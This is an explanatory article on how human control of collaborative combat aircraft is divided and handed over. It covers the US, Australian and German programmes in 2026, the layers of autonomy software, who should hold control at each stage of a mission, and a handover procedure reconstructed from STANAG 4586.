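# Human control of autonomous combat aircraft: who holds it and how it is handed over

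## What it means to control an aircraft that flies itself

A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), also commonly called a "loyal wingman", is an uncrewed jet with its own autonomy software, built to work with crewed aircraft under human direction. It carries sensors, jamming equipment or weapons. It is meant to extend the reach of a crewed fighter and take on risk that would otherwise fall to a pilot, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). For most of a flight, nobody steers it. The person giving it orders may be a fighter pilot, an officer aboard a command aircraft or an operator on the ground, and that role can pass from one person to another during a mission.

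Airbus, which is preparing two types of CCA for the German Air Force, distinguishes them from older drones by saying that a person tasks a CCA rather than flies it. Tasking means giving the aircraft a goal or manoeuvre to carry out, such as patrolling an area, without steering it by hand. In Airbus's example, a pilot orders the aircraft to scan a sector, and the software works out the flight path, runs the sensors and sends data back to the cockpit. Airbus is describing a product it has yet to deliver, but the basic method has been used in flight. Executive Gov reported that in October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave broad instructions to a single American prototype, and the software on board turned them into manoeuvres.

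The US Air Force has flown the MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller-driven drone, in combat since 2007. A pilot in a ground station flies it over a data link, and a sensor operator in the next seat works the camera and the targeting laser. An autopilot can hold a course, but the crew looks after that one aircraft for as long as it has the controls. Whoever sits in those two seats therefore controls the aircraft. Air forces want CCA partly to avoid this arrangement, because they hope to put more aircraft in the air without training more aircrew. Portfolio's *Megtörtént a nagy áttörés az amerikai teszten* (2026), a Hungarian news report, points out that if each aircraft needs constant, dedicated supervision from the ground, the work has only moved from the cockpit to the control station.

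A missile also flies itself, and some missiles can accept a new target in flight. But a missile makes one trip, and the decision to fire it is usually the decision to attack. A CCA takes off before any attack is approved, may receive several tasks from several people, and is supposed to return. Its price also sets it apart. In February 2024 the Air Force Secretary expected each early CCA to cost a quarter to a third as much as an F-35 fighter, which TWZ's *Everything New We Just Learned About The Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* calculated as roughly $20.5 million to $27.5 million. A commander might accept losing such an aircraft on a dangerous mission but would not routinely plan to.

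### Six powers and one mission

"Control" of a CCA can mean at least six powers, and they need not belong to the same person. In a hypothetical mission, two F-35s and a CCA are looking for a mobile air-defence radar near a coast. The CCA left its base an hour ago under a launch and recovery operator, the person on the ground who supervises taxi, take-off and landing. That operator has since handed it over, and it now patrols on the orders of one of the F-35 pilots. A specialist at a ground station has pointed its camera at a vehicle that could be the radar. An air battle manager, an officer who directs aircraft from a radar plane, must approve any attack.

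| Power | What the holder can do | Who holds it at this moment |
|---|---|---|
| Command over the unit | Decide which missions the squadron's aircraft fly and who may direct them | The squadron commander, at the home base |
| Tasking | Give the aircraft a goal or a manoeuvre | The F-35 pilot |
| Steering | Set heading, height and speed by hand | Nobody: software flies the path |
| Sensor control | Point the camera or radar and choose who receives the data | The specialist at the ground station |
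| Weapon-release authority | Approve an attack on a particular target | The air battle manager |
| Power to abort | Call off a task or an attack | The F-35 pilot and the air battle manager |

Now suppose enemy fighters appear. The pilot orders the CCA to turn and screen the F-35s just as the air battle manager approves the attack on the vehicle. Both are acting within their authority, but the aircraft cannot carry out both orders at the same time. Everyone involved has to know in advance whose order prevails.

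Custody is a working term for that position. The operator with custody is the one person whose orders the aircraft will currently obey and who is responsible for supervising it. (Military staff also use "custody" of a target to mean keeping track of it with sensors.) In the example, the F-35 pilot has custody. The air battle manager's approval permits an attack but does not direct the aircraft, so the CCA turns to screen the fighters and the attack waits. A handover occurs when the pilot passes custody, or a stated part of it, to another operator.

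Control was split more simply in a recent test of the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a CCA that Boeing developed in Australia. The aircraft flew itself to the target area off California and manoeuvred to the best point for releasing a small glide bomb, but it could not release the bomb until its operator authorised the drop, according to New Atlas' *Boeing’s Ghost Bat drone drops first precision bomb over California*. The operator was at a ground control station, according to UA.News' *Boeing Ghost Bat drone drops bomb in US for first time*, which cites a Defense News report. Neither outlet reports whether the operator had also set the task, which anyone trying to establish who had custody would need to know.

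### Flight autonomy and mission autonomy

The software in these examples has two layers. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft flying safely and follows a commanded path. Mission autonomy turns a task into decisions about where to fly and what to do. If a pilot orders a patrol, the mission autonomy chooses the track and decides where to point the radar. It passes the path to the flight autonomy, which moves the control surfaces and the throttle to follow it.

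Different companies can supply the two layers. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), a set of briefing slides, the aircraft maker is responsible for the primary flight functions and a separate provider writes the software for tactical and mission functions. The layers fit together through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a set of US government-owned interfaces that allows mission autonomy from different makers to run on different aircraft. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, A-GRA consists of standard interfaces and reference code, which a consortium including the Air Force developed along with a toolkit for software developers. The aircraft maker then integrates both layers into the jet.

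The Air Force has two motives for this. One is bargaining power, since it can replace a software supplier without replacing the aircraft. The other is that it can update mission software quickly without affecting airworthiness, because A-GRA keeps that software apart from safety-critical systems, according to *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*, the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's July 2026 announcement that made the standard public. David Alexander, the president of General Atomics Aeronautical Systems, told an Air Force symposium in 2024 that a company that must repeat the whole airworthiness process for every new capability is going to fail, TWZ reported.

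Flights have provided evidence that the layers can be separated. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the Air Force's own page on the standard, lists a flight in which Anduril's prototype YFQ-44A began under Shield AI's Hivemind software and switched in the air to Anduril's own. It also lists a flight of General Atomics' YFQ-42A with a third company's software, during which an operator on the ground issued commands for more than four hours. The page's broader claim that software can move between aircraft types in hours rather than months deserves some caution because it comes from the programme's sponsor. Swapping software also does not show that each version behaves well in combat.

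Two mission autonomy products may respond to the same order with different manoeuvres, much as two human wingmen would. An operator taking custody would therefore want to know which software and version is running, as well as how much fuel and how many weapons are left. The Air Force lists a "common user experience" among the things that A-GRA should make possible. Similar screens would help, but they could also hide differences in behaviour. A-GRA, as the Air Force describes it, covers how software and aircraft work together. It does not settle whose orders prevail, which remains a matter for procedure.

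### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Officials and manufacturers usually describe human control with one of two phrases. A human is "in the loop" if the system cannot take a certain action until a person approves it. Portfolio uses the phrase this way for the Ghost Bat test, in which the ground operator kept final approval of the bomb release. A human is "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in.

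"In the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's role in one particular action. An operator can be in the loop for the release of a bomb and only on the loop for the route to the target, so saying that an aircraft "has a human in the loop" means little without naming the action the human must approve.

Even with that added, the label does not show who has custody. The air battle manager in the invented mission is in the loop for the attack but does not have custody. The F-35 pilot has custody and is on the loop for navigation. If that pilot hands the CCA to the other F-35, a different person becomes responsible for the aircraft, but the "in the loop" label is still true because the attack still needs a human's approval. It would also remain true if the handover went wrong and each pilot believed the other was responsible for the CCA.

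The phrase also covers a wide range of arrangements. In the same 2024 discussion, Alexander said the industry was not far from having half a dozen or a dozen CCAs fly ahead on their own and work out among themselves, 50 times a second, which of them would shoot at a target. He stressed that a human would stay in the loop for the foreseeable future. In that arrangement, a person could approve the attack but could hardly follow the exchange that determines which aircraft carries it out. Whether that person controls the group, or only one decision about it, depends on which of the six powers "control" refers to.

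### The programmes in late 2026

The US programme is the largest. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered both the General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance and the Anduril FQ-44A Fury into production (the prototypes' designations begin with a Y). Military Times reported that the service expected to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade but would not disclose the value of the contracts or how many of each type it was buying. By September the target had grown to at least 500 aircraft by 2032, with another 500 new drones wanted to succeed the MQ-9 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). The long-term goal is a fleet of 1,000. The Air Force has asked for $996.5 million for fiscal 2027 to buy collaborative combat aircraft, according to Airforce Technology.

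The Air Force is choosing the mission software in a separate, slower process, so it is buying the jets before it has decided whose software will interpret an operator's orders. Six companies are in a six-year pool, and three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) are competing first. The Air Force plans to name one primary supplier for the first batch of aircraft by summer 2027, but it may license software from any of the six at any time.

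The first Fury built in Ohio had left the production line by the end of July (Ryan, 2026, *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*). In September, the Air Force took delivery of an FQ-42 at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada (Singsit, 2026, *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances*). General Atomics is still building its aircraft with its own money while government funding plans advance (Airforce Technology, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*).

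On 26 October, CCA flew in formation and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) describes this as the first such flight, but the account comes from Shield AI, whose software flew the aircraft. The company did not state how many aircraft took part or of which type, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. In November a YFQ-42A fired its first air-to-air missile, some months after the YFQ-44A had done so. Earlier flights with inert weapons were partly to check that the aircraft carried out operator commands precisely, according to an Air Force statement quoted in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026). Both types were due to take part in an exercise called Emerald Flag in December.

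The Air Force expects these aircraft to enter operational service around the end of the decade, according to *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026). So far, public information about how people control them comes from prototypes and experimental units, often through the manufacturers.

Australia is further along in some respects. According to Arthur (2026), in *Australia prepares for next batch of 'Ghost Bat' warplane buddy drones*, its air force was on track in February to have 10 operational MQ-28 Ghost Bats by 2028. In December 2025, a Ghost Bat working with an Australian E-7A Wedgetail, an airborne radar plane, fired a missile at a target drone. The bomb test in California became public around 1 December 2026. According to UA.News, Boeing did not say when the test took place or whether the bomb hit, but New Atlas wrote that it landed on target.

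In Europe, Airbus plans for the German Air Force to be operating the U740 Valkyrie, a version of an American drone with Airbus's own mission system, by 2029. It plans to deliver its larger U760 Ravenstorm in the early 2030s. The US Navy and Marine Corps each have their own CCA programme and are working closely with the Air Force on common control systems. Trevithick writes that the three services want any of their operators to be able to pass control of an aircraft to an operator in another service.

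## Choosing who should hold control at each stage of a mission

A CCA is likely to take orders from many people in a single flight. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen commands the US Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, which has worked on tactics and procedures for these aircraft since 2024. In February 2026 he told an Air & Space Forces Association panel that a CCA would have no single operator and that dozens of people might interact with it over a day (transcript, AFA, *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force*, 2026). Only one of them can have custody at any moment, so planners have to choose who has it at each stage.

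Six kinds of people could plausibly hold control of the aircraft. They differ in what they can see, how good their link to the aircraft is, how much attention they can spare and how much danger they are in. The comparison below relies on judgement about the nature of each job, not on measurement, and any row could be wrong for a particular mission.

| Candidate | What the person can see | Link to the aircraft | Free attention | Exposure |
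|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch and recovery operator | The runway and the aircraft's own systems data | Short and direct near the base | High | High if enemy missiles can reach the base |
| Ground mission operator | Only what the data link delivers | Usually long, through a satellite or relay | High | Low if far from the fighting |
| Fighter pilot | The local fight | Short and direct when flying nearby | Low, and lowest in combat | High |
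| Battle manager in a command aircraft | A wide radar picture | Direct within line of sight | Medium: other aircraft need directing too | Medium to high |
| Tanker crew | Little on older tankers, more on new ones | Direct near the refuelling area | Low while refuelling | Medium |
| Command centre | The whole campaign, with less local detail | Long | Many staff, but many missions | Far from the front, but at a fixed address |

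### Operators on the ground

Around an airfield, the launch and recovery operator is best placed to hold control, because that person can watch the runway, talk to air traffic control and reach the CCA over a short radio link. This advantage shrinks with distance, and the direct link fails once the CCA is below the horizon. A ground mission operator, who supervises the CCA after departure, usually needs a satellite or another aircraft to relay the signal, but has no aircraft of their own to fly and can work far from the enemy.

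One piece of equipment can serve both jobs. Between 5 and 12 April 2026, airmen from the Experimental Operations Unit used a rugged laptop to run daily flights of a YFQ-44A at Edwards Air Force Base in California. With the laptop, they loaded mission plans, started the automatic taxi and take-off, sent new orders in flight and handled the data afterwards, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*. The aircraft had flown in from Anduril's test site, and the unit took over at Edwards. Jensen said in a statement that a "warfighter", not an engineer or test pilot, controlled the aircraft on every sortie.

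The airmen worked from a mock forward base that lacked the facilities of a large one. In a war, the Air Force wants to spread its aircraft and people among many small sites to make them harder to hit. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators* describes fitting the aircraft into that plan as a central aim of the exercise. A laptop is much easier to move than a control station with its own building. But a base close enough to the fighting to give the operator a better, direct link may also be within range of enemy missiles.

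The April flights are good evidence that ordinary airmen can work the equipment, but much weaker evidence that they can supervise a CCA in combat. The 412th Test Wing worked alongside the airmen. According to Edwards Air Force Base, officials had to combine the legal authorities of a testing command and an operational command to hold the event so early. The magazine does not report how far the aircraft flew from the laptop, or whether the person who launched it also gave it tasks in flight.

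A later exercise at Creech, in Nevada, came closer to a real mission. The unit flew the Fury alongside crewed fighters, whose type the Air Force did not specify, according to AIN's *U.S. Air Force Extends Collaborative Combat Aircraft Trials* (2026). This does not mean that the fighters' crews controlled the Fury.

### The fighter pilot

A fighter pilot can see an enemy aircraft turn and send the CCA a new order over a short link, without waiting for a distant station. The F-22 flight of October 2026 showed the basic arrangement working. The Fury manoeuvred and carried out simulated combat tasks at the pilot's direction, according to *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026). Jensen had explained how it works at the February panel, after an earlier F-22 demonstration with a stand-in drone. The pilot enters a command on a tablet, a data link carries it to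 the mission autonomy, and the CCA reports back so that the pilot can check what it is doing.

Pilots have little attention left for this. Michael Atwood of General Atomics flew in a jet with such a tablet and found it "really hard to fly the airplane", let alone use its weapons and think about a second aircraft, according to The War Zone's *Skunk Works Tests See AI-Enabled L-29 Jets Fly Mock Air-To-Air Mission*. Jensen called the burden "quite high", though he expects better autonomy to reduce it. The problem was still unsolved in December 2026, when Trevithick reported that Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition official, had said operators already had more to deal with than they could manage. The pilot's local view is most useful in a fight, but that is also when the pilot is busiest and most likely to be shot down.

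A longer-range link would let the pilot stay further back. *Autonodyne’s Bashi tablet aids F-35 to MQ-20 remote command demo* (Singsit, 2026) describes a demonstration at Edwards of remote command from an F-35 to an MQ-20, an older jet drone, over a link that worked beyond the line of sight. But a pilot who controls a CCA from far away sees less of what is happening around it, which removes part of the reason for giving a pilot control.

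### Battle managers and tanker crews

Air battle managers already direct aircraft that other people fly. In June 2025 Boeing (2025) announced that one operator aboard an Australian E-7A Wedgetail had taken control of two MQ-28 Ghost Bats in flight and a third, simulated one for a mission against an airborne target. The mission was practice for one of the Ghost Bats' intended roles, which is to fly ahead of crewed aircraft and protect them. Boeing called the trial a first step towards building its partners' software into the E-7A, which suggests the operator was using equipment added for the trial.

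The trial is evidence that one person aboard a radar plane can direct three aircraft, at least when one of them is simulated. Boeing's announcement gave no figures for how often the operator had to step in and did not mention whether the operator had other duties. It also omitted exactly where and when the flight took place, as The War Zone's *MQ-28 Ghost Bats Controlled From E-7 Wedgetail In Loyal Wingman Test* notes.

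Lockheed Martin tried a similar arrangement in 2024. A battle manager riding in an L-39, a small training jet, used a touchscreen to assign targets to two L-29 jets flown by AI software. The L-29s then worked together against two mock enemy jets, using simulated weapons, The War Zone reported. It was the company's third test in the series and the first to include a human battle manager in real time.

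Neither account describes any threat to the controller's own aircraft. In a war, a radar plane is a large and valuable target, so its crew has a conflict of interest that an operator on the ground far from the fighting does not. If enemy fighters come close, the battle manager has a strong reason to pull the CCA back as an escort, even if the F-35s further forward need it more.

An air force also needs suitable command aircraft. The War Zone noted that the US Air Force's plan to buy E-7s was in doubt when Boeing announced the trial. The US services do have older radar planes, and a Ghost Bat flew alongside two types, the E-3 and the E-2D, while supporting the Experimental Operations Unit in a June 2026 exercise (Military Embedded Systems' *Collaborative combat aircraft flown in Exercise Valient Shield 2026 by Boeing* (2026)). This does not show that either crew gave it orders.

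Tanker crews are weaker candidates for control. In February 2023 General CQ Brown, then the Air Force's chief of staff, asked whether someone could operate a CCA from the back of a KC-46 tanker, according to Air Force Times (2023). The KC-46 has modern data links and defences, and its crew has a good picture of the battle. But it made up only 19 per cent of the US tanker fleet in 2025, and the rest were KC-135s, which have none of these advantages, according to Leachman (2025), who wanted CCA to escort the older tankers. A KC-135 crew did receive video and sensor data from a drone in one test, The War Zone reported, but receiving that data does not let a crew control the drone.

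Air forces also protect tankers by keeping them far from enemy defences, so a tanker crew would often be far away when a CCA needed new orders. The strongest case for giving the crew control applies only during refuelling, which is brief. In a concept for automated refuelling published by the US Defense Standardization Program, the tanker crew controls the airspace around the tanker and commands the uncrewed aircraft taking fuel, while that aircraft's operator approves each move from one position to the next.

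### The cockpit against the command centre

Staff in a command centre turn a commander's objectives into a list of targets, match flights and weapons to those targets, and publish a daily air tasking order that assigns units their flights. Before any operator takes control of a CCA, the staff have largely decided through that order what it will carry and which mission it will join. This raises the question of whether they should also direct it in the air.

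In 2024, a researcher and three serving US colonels took up that question in *Cockpit or Command Center*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The paper describes a trade-off between tactical responsiveness, the ability to change what a CCA is doing as soon as the situation around it changes, and operational effectiveness, the ability to concentrate aircraft where the whole campaign needs them. A pilot is better placed for responsiveness, and a command centre for effectiveness.

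In one of their examples, a squadron of F-35s and its CCA are hunting enemy aircraft. The command post learns that enemy fighters are about to attack a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away and will probably overwhelm its defenders. If the command post can redirect the CCA without going through the flight leader, it can send them to help. The F-35s then carry on alone, at greater risk than their pilots planned for. Whether that is right depends on facts about the wider battle that the flight leader probably cannot see, but the command post may not know how badly the F-35s need the CCA at that moment.

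To decide which quality matters more, the CSIS paper uses a hypothetical regional war against an equally capable enemy. After thirty days of fighting, neither side controls the air and the front line is static. The coalition is considering three air campaigns.

In counterair, the fight for control of the air, CSIS favours control from the cockpit when the coalition is hunting for enemy aircraft and air defences. In one scenario, two F-35s, each with four CCA, meet more enemy aircraft than they expected. The flight leader orders the CCA to jam and harass the enemy while the crewed jets pull back and regroup. When the coalition is defending itself, it has to coordinate its aircraft with ships, ground radars and missile batteries across a large area, and much of the work is shooting down incoming missiles. Unlike a pilot, an air defence commander in a radar plane or a ground command centre can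 coordinate all of this.

For interdiction, which means attacking supplies and transport before they reach the front, the paper favours control by the command centre. In its example, a ship and a land battery launch a salvo of Tomahawk cruise missiles. The command centre assigns nearby CCA to protect the missiles from enemy fighters because it is already coordinating the launches. But on flights that search an area for mobile targets, the pilot should direct the CCA, because nobody knows in advance what those flights will find.

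Close air support means attacking enemy forces that are near friendly troops. The paper's choice of controller for this mission is the joint terminal attack controller (JTAC), a specialist on the ground with the troops who directs aircraft onto targets. In the scenario, enemy forces try to break out of a beach landing site and seize an airport, and JTACs with the defending troops can take control of CCA as the battle shifts.

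The scenarios are useful illustrations, but they include no measurements. The paper does not compare how the same battle turns out under a pilot's control and under a command centre's. Its answers follow mostly from how it describes each mission. If the situation changes quickly, for example, control goes to someone closer to the fighting. The paper recommends wargames and large flying exercises to test its ideas.

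The paper assumes that all sides in its imagined war can still use space and cyber systems to support their forces, which particularly helps the case for control from a command centre. A distant command centre may well need satellites to reach a CCA, so an enemy that could jam or destroy those satellites would weaken the case for central control, even for interdiction. The paper also helps the case for cockpit control somewhat, by assuming that pilots can handle the workload. The flight leader in the counterair example has to redirect as many as eight CCA just after discovering that she is outnumbered. The paper proposes giving pilots a set of prepared missions that they can assign quickly, but it does not show that a pilot in her position could manage even that.

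A mission can also change type partway through. The F-35s in the first example were on an offensive mission, which would put the CCA under a pilot, until the command post wanted the same aircraft for a defensive one. Choosing a controller by mission type is a sensible default, but planners also need a rule for who can take the CCA from its current controller.

Much of the conflict eases if the command centre decides which mission a CCA supports and the pilot decides what it does on that mission. Military doctrine already makes a similar distinction. The centre can then move the aircraft to another battle and leave its manoeuvres to the pilot, who can respond to a surprise without changing the air plan.

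### Owning an aircraft and controlling it in flight

The unit that owns a CCA might never direct it in combat. General Kenneth Wilsbach, then the nominee for Air Force chief of staff, told senators in October 2025 that the service could form squadrons made up entirely of CCA (Trimble, *USAF Could Create Standalone CCA Squadrons, Wilsbach Says*). At the February panel, Jensen said the Air Force was calling them "autonomous fighter squadrons". Colonel Timothy Helfrich, also on the panel, said CCA would not have to share bases with the crewed aircraft they work with. An F-35 pilot might therefore take control of a CCA that flies from a base they have never visited and belongs to a squadron whose members they have never met.

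In US doctrine, operational control (OPCON) is one command's authority to assign tasks to another command's forces, set their objectives and direct them in carrying out a mission. Many officers believe that OPCON also lets them change the internal organization of a unit attached to their command, but joint doctrine does not give them that power, according to the U.S. Army's *Understanding OPCON*.

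Tactical control, or TACON, is narrower. An older Army training text, *Joint Staff Organization*, defines it as the detailed and usually local direction of the movements needed for a mission or task. It includes no authority over how the unit is organised, administered or supplied.

Suppose an Air Force squadron lends a CCA to a Navy carrier group for an afternoon. An Air Force commander keeps operational control, and the Navy commander receives tactical control for the mission. The Navy commander can send the CCA to screen Navy fighters but cannot move it into a Navy squadron or rewrite its maintenance schedule.

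The Navy commander still has to choose someone to operate the aircraft. OPCON and TACON describe relations between commands, so neither determines which operator's messages the aircraft will act on. A commander can have tactical control of a CCA without having a radio that can reach it. The pilot who can reach it has custody, but must operate it within the limits the commander has set.

### Why the services want each other's aircraft

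In 2023 Rear Admiral Andrew Loiselle, then director of the US Navy's air warfare division, said he was very close to signing an agreement that would let the Navy control Air Force CCA and the Air Force control the Navy's. The Navy had already installed a control station for uncrewed aircraft on three carriers, according to The War Zone's *Navy Carrier-Based Drones Will Be Able To Be Controlled*. Later that year Andrew Hunter, the Air Force's acquisition chief, said the two services wanted CCA for very similar missions and that the Air Force should adopt Navy solutions that worked, according to DefenseScoop (2023).

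Transferring control between services is attractive in large part because of the distances involved. The War Zone gives the example of a B-21 bomber flying to a distant target. The bomber could take control of CCA launched from a carrier near the fighting, keep them through the most dangerous part of the route and return them to the Navy on the way out. The CCA could then have a shorter range than the bomber, and the Air Force would not need a base nearby. Crewed aircraft from both services could also use the same group of CCA while in the area, then leave it for the next aircraft to arrive.

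Sharing control also makes the force harder to disable. If an attack knocks out the control station on a ship, another station in the air or on land could take over its aircraft, but only if that station has a link to them, a trained operator and permission to give orders. An operator who is already supervising several aircraft may be little help.

The services have made some progress on the technical part. The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps agreed on a common baseline for command and control, communications, autonomy and mission systems, according to Aviation Week's *How the U.S. Services Are Teaming For Collaborative Combat Aircraft*. Glenn Ferguson, who directs Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat programme, said in 2026 that shared interfaces would also let American and Australian fighter pilots take turns controlling the same Ghost Bat (Trimble, 2026, *Common Standard Opens Up CCA Sharing Between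 Australia, U.S.*).

Ferguson, who sells the aircraft, was describing a technical ability. An American pilot who takes control of an Australian Ghost Bat would also need to know which country's rules apply and whether Australia can retake control during the mission.

### One mission, stage by stage

In a typical Ghost Bat mission described by Ferguson, a launch and recovery operator oversees take-off and then hands the aircraft to the crew of an E-7A, F-35A or F/A-18F, who give it a task, The War Zone reported. The table below covers more stages, using the hypothetical hunt for an air-defence radar near a coast. It does not show any air force's actual procedure. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of flying guidance for CCA, according to *A Rulebook for Surprises*, a test pilot's 2026 essay in War on the Rocks. Those volumes may divide the work differently.

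| Stage | Who has custody | Who else may give orders | Who may abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi and take-off | Launch and recovery operator | Air traffic control, through the operator | Launch and recovery operator; squadron commander |
| Flight towards the coast | Ground mission operator | Command centre may change the destination, through the operator | Ground mission operator; command centre |
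| Refuelling, if the aircraft can do it | Ground mission operator, except for movements close to the tanker | Tanker crew, for those movements | Tanker crew; ground mission operator |
| Waiting for the F-35s | Battle manager in the radar plane | Command centre may assign another mission, through the battle manager | Battle manager; command centre |
| Search for the radar | Lead F-35 pilot | Ground specialist may point the camera; battle manager may request a new search area | Lead pilot; battle manager |
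| Attack | Lead F-35 pilot | Battle manager approves or refuses the target | Lead pilot; battle manager |
| Flight home | Ground mission operator | Command centre may choose another base, through the operator | Ground mission operator; command centre |
| Landing | Launch and recovery operator at the landing base | Air traffic control, through the operator | Launch and recovery operator |

Most orders from other people go through the person with custody. The command centre, for example, tells the ground mission operator to change the destination, and the operator tells the aircraft. This adds a few seconds, but it prevents two people from sending the CCA in different directions. The tanker crew and the camera specialist are exceptions, because each directly controls a small, clearly stated part of the aircraft's work.

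More people can abort an action than can order one, since stopping is often safer than continuing. But the consequences of an abort depend on the stage. An aborted take-off leaves the CCA on the runway. An aborted landing sends it back into the air, where it needs fuel and somewhere to go. If the battle manager calls off the attack, the lead pilot still has custody and has to give the CCA another task.

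The plan includes five full handovers, plus a partial one to the tanker crew and back. Somebody could misunderstand who is in charge at each one, so a planner might remove some. The first and last would be unnecessary if one ground team at the same base handled launch, cruise and landing, as the laptop might allow when the link is good enough. The ground mission operator could also pass the CCA straight to the F-35 pilot, which would leave two full handovers. But if the F-35s were late, the operator would be supervising the CCA near a defended coast over a long link.

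The choice should also depend on how much attention each person can spare. The War on the Rocks essay proposes that manuals for these aircraft include the operator's available attention in the risk calculation for a task. In this mission, the lead pilot may have plenty during the search and almost none if enemy fighters appear. The battle manager is then the obvious person to take over the CCA, unless enemy fighters are approaching the radar plane too. The crews need to agree before take-off on a third choice for that case, such as the pilot of the second F-35 or the ground mission operator.

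## Handing control from one operator to another, step by step

By December 2026 no air force had published its procedure for handing over a CCA. The sequence below is therefore a reconstruction from public standards for drones and robots, the US Air Force's long practice of passing the MQ-9 between crews, and civil rules. In the example, the battle manager in the radar plane has custody of the CCA waiting off the coast, and the lead F-35 pilot is about to take it over for the search.

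1. The two operators agree which aircraft will change hands, which powers go with it, and when.
2. They check that the pilot's link works in both directions, that the aircraft will accept the pilot as its controller, and that the settings in the cockpit match those the aircraft is using.
3. The battle manager briefs the pilot on the CCA's position, fuel, current task, faults, weapons state and lost-link plan (what it will do if no operator can reach it).
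4. The pilot requests control.
5. The battle manager releases it.
6. The aircraft confirms to both of them that the pilot now has custody.
7. The pilot sends a harmless command and checks that the aircraft obeys.
8. Both record the time.

Steps 1 to 3 can take several minutes, and the crews can do them while the CCA circles with no urgent task. Steps 4 to 6 should take seconds. The battle manager keeps watching until step 7 is complete. In a fight, the crews may have to cut the briefing short, and the pilot may then take over an aircraft without knowing whether it has enough fuel to get home.

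### Agreeing what will pass

"You have the aircraft" is ambiguous when one person can steer a CCA and another can point its camera. STANAG 4586, NATO's standard for the interfaces between drones and their control stations, has more exact terms. Its five levels of interoperability describe how much of a drone another station can use.

| Level | What the station can do | Who might hold it in the radar hunt |
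|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive sensor data indirectly, through another station | Staff at the command centre |
| 2 | Receive sensor data directly from the aircraft | The second F-35 pilot |
| 3 | Control and monitor a payload, such as a camera | The specialist at the ground station |
| 4 | Control and monitor the aircraft, except for launch and recovery | The lead F-35 pilot |
| 5 | Control and monitor launch and recovery | The launch and recovery operator |

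In the draft of the standard's third edition, the levels are independent, so a higher level does not include the lower ones. A station with level 4 can direct the aircraft but cannot control its camera unless it also has level 3. The aircraft grants level 3 separately for each payload, so one station can control the camera and another the radar. A station can also have permission only to monitor. The pilot and the battle manager might therefore agree that the pilot will take control of the aircraft (level 4) and its radar (level 3), while the ground specialist keeps control of the camera and the pilot only monitors it.

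Weapons also count as payload, so passing level 4 control to the pilot does not by itself let the pilot command the weapons. Neither level gives anyone permission to attack.

The draft defines almost no common messages for Level 5. It includes a few standard flight modes, such as launch, automatic landing and breaking off a landing, but leaves everything more complicated to equipment made for the particular aircraft. A station that can direct a CCA in flight may therefore be unable to land it, and a base that offers to take a diverted CCA needs the right equipment as well as a runway.

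NATO published the third edition of *STANAG 4586* in November 2012, and the message details in this section come from its draft. A standards catalogue lists the successor, NATO's *STANAG 4586* (2017), as the current edition, so equipment built to that text may differ. A CCA may also use other messages altogether, although its designers would face the same choices. Full compliance would not give two air forces a handover procedure, because the standard does not specify an operating concept or how skilled the operators must be.

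### One controller or several

The draft allows one station to control the aircraft while another controls a payload, but two stations cannot control the same payload at once. This division lets a busy pilot leave the camera to someone with time to study the picture. But the two jobs affect each other. If the pilot turns the CCA away from the coast, the specialist may lose sight of the vehicle that could be the radar.

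NATO's draft resolves such conflicts by ranking the two operators. A station that controls a payload keeps control until it releases the payload, disconnects, or receives a request for the payload from the station that controls the aircraft. So the lead pilot could take the camera by requesting it, without the specialist's consent, but the specialist has no matching right to take the aircraft.

This rule gives priority to the person responsible for the aircraft's safety, which is sensible when the CCA is about to hit something or run out of fuel. It works less well when the specialist is seconds from identifying the vehicle and the pilot takes the camera out of curiosity. Because the message looks the same in both cases, crews also need a verbal procedure, such as having the pilot announce the reason before taking a payload.

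### Checking the link and the settings

Receiving data from an aircraft does not prove that the aircraft can receive orders. A pilot might see the CCA's position on a tablet while a weak transmitter or a wrong code blocks every order. Under the draft, a station can request to monitor the aircraft before requesting control, which lets the pilot compare the aircraft's reports with the battle manager's briefing. If the battle manager mentions one fault and the aircraft reports two, the pilot and battle manager can resolve the difference before control changes hands.

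The pilot also has to connect to the right aircraft. In the draft's scheme, each aircraft and each control station has a unique identification number, and the aircraft can report its tail number, current mission and air traffic control call sign. When four identical CCA are circling in the same area, the pilot and the battle manager should read one of these to each other, not just point at a symbol on their separate screens.

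Settings matter because an aircraft acts on the values it receives. Suppose the CCA is circling at 30,000 feet, but the pilot's tablet still shows 22,000 feet from an earlier task. The draft requires an aircraft to start manoeuvring as soon as it receives a new steering command. If the tablet sends height and heading together, the pilot's first small turn also starts an 8,000-foot descent.

Units cause a subtler version of this problem. A steering command can give height in four ways, including height above the ground and height by air pressure, and speed in three. At 30,000 feet, a jet whose airspeed indicator reads about 290 knots is moving through the air at about 450 knots. Two operators who agree on "four-fifty" without saying which speed they mean may have different speeds in mind.

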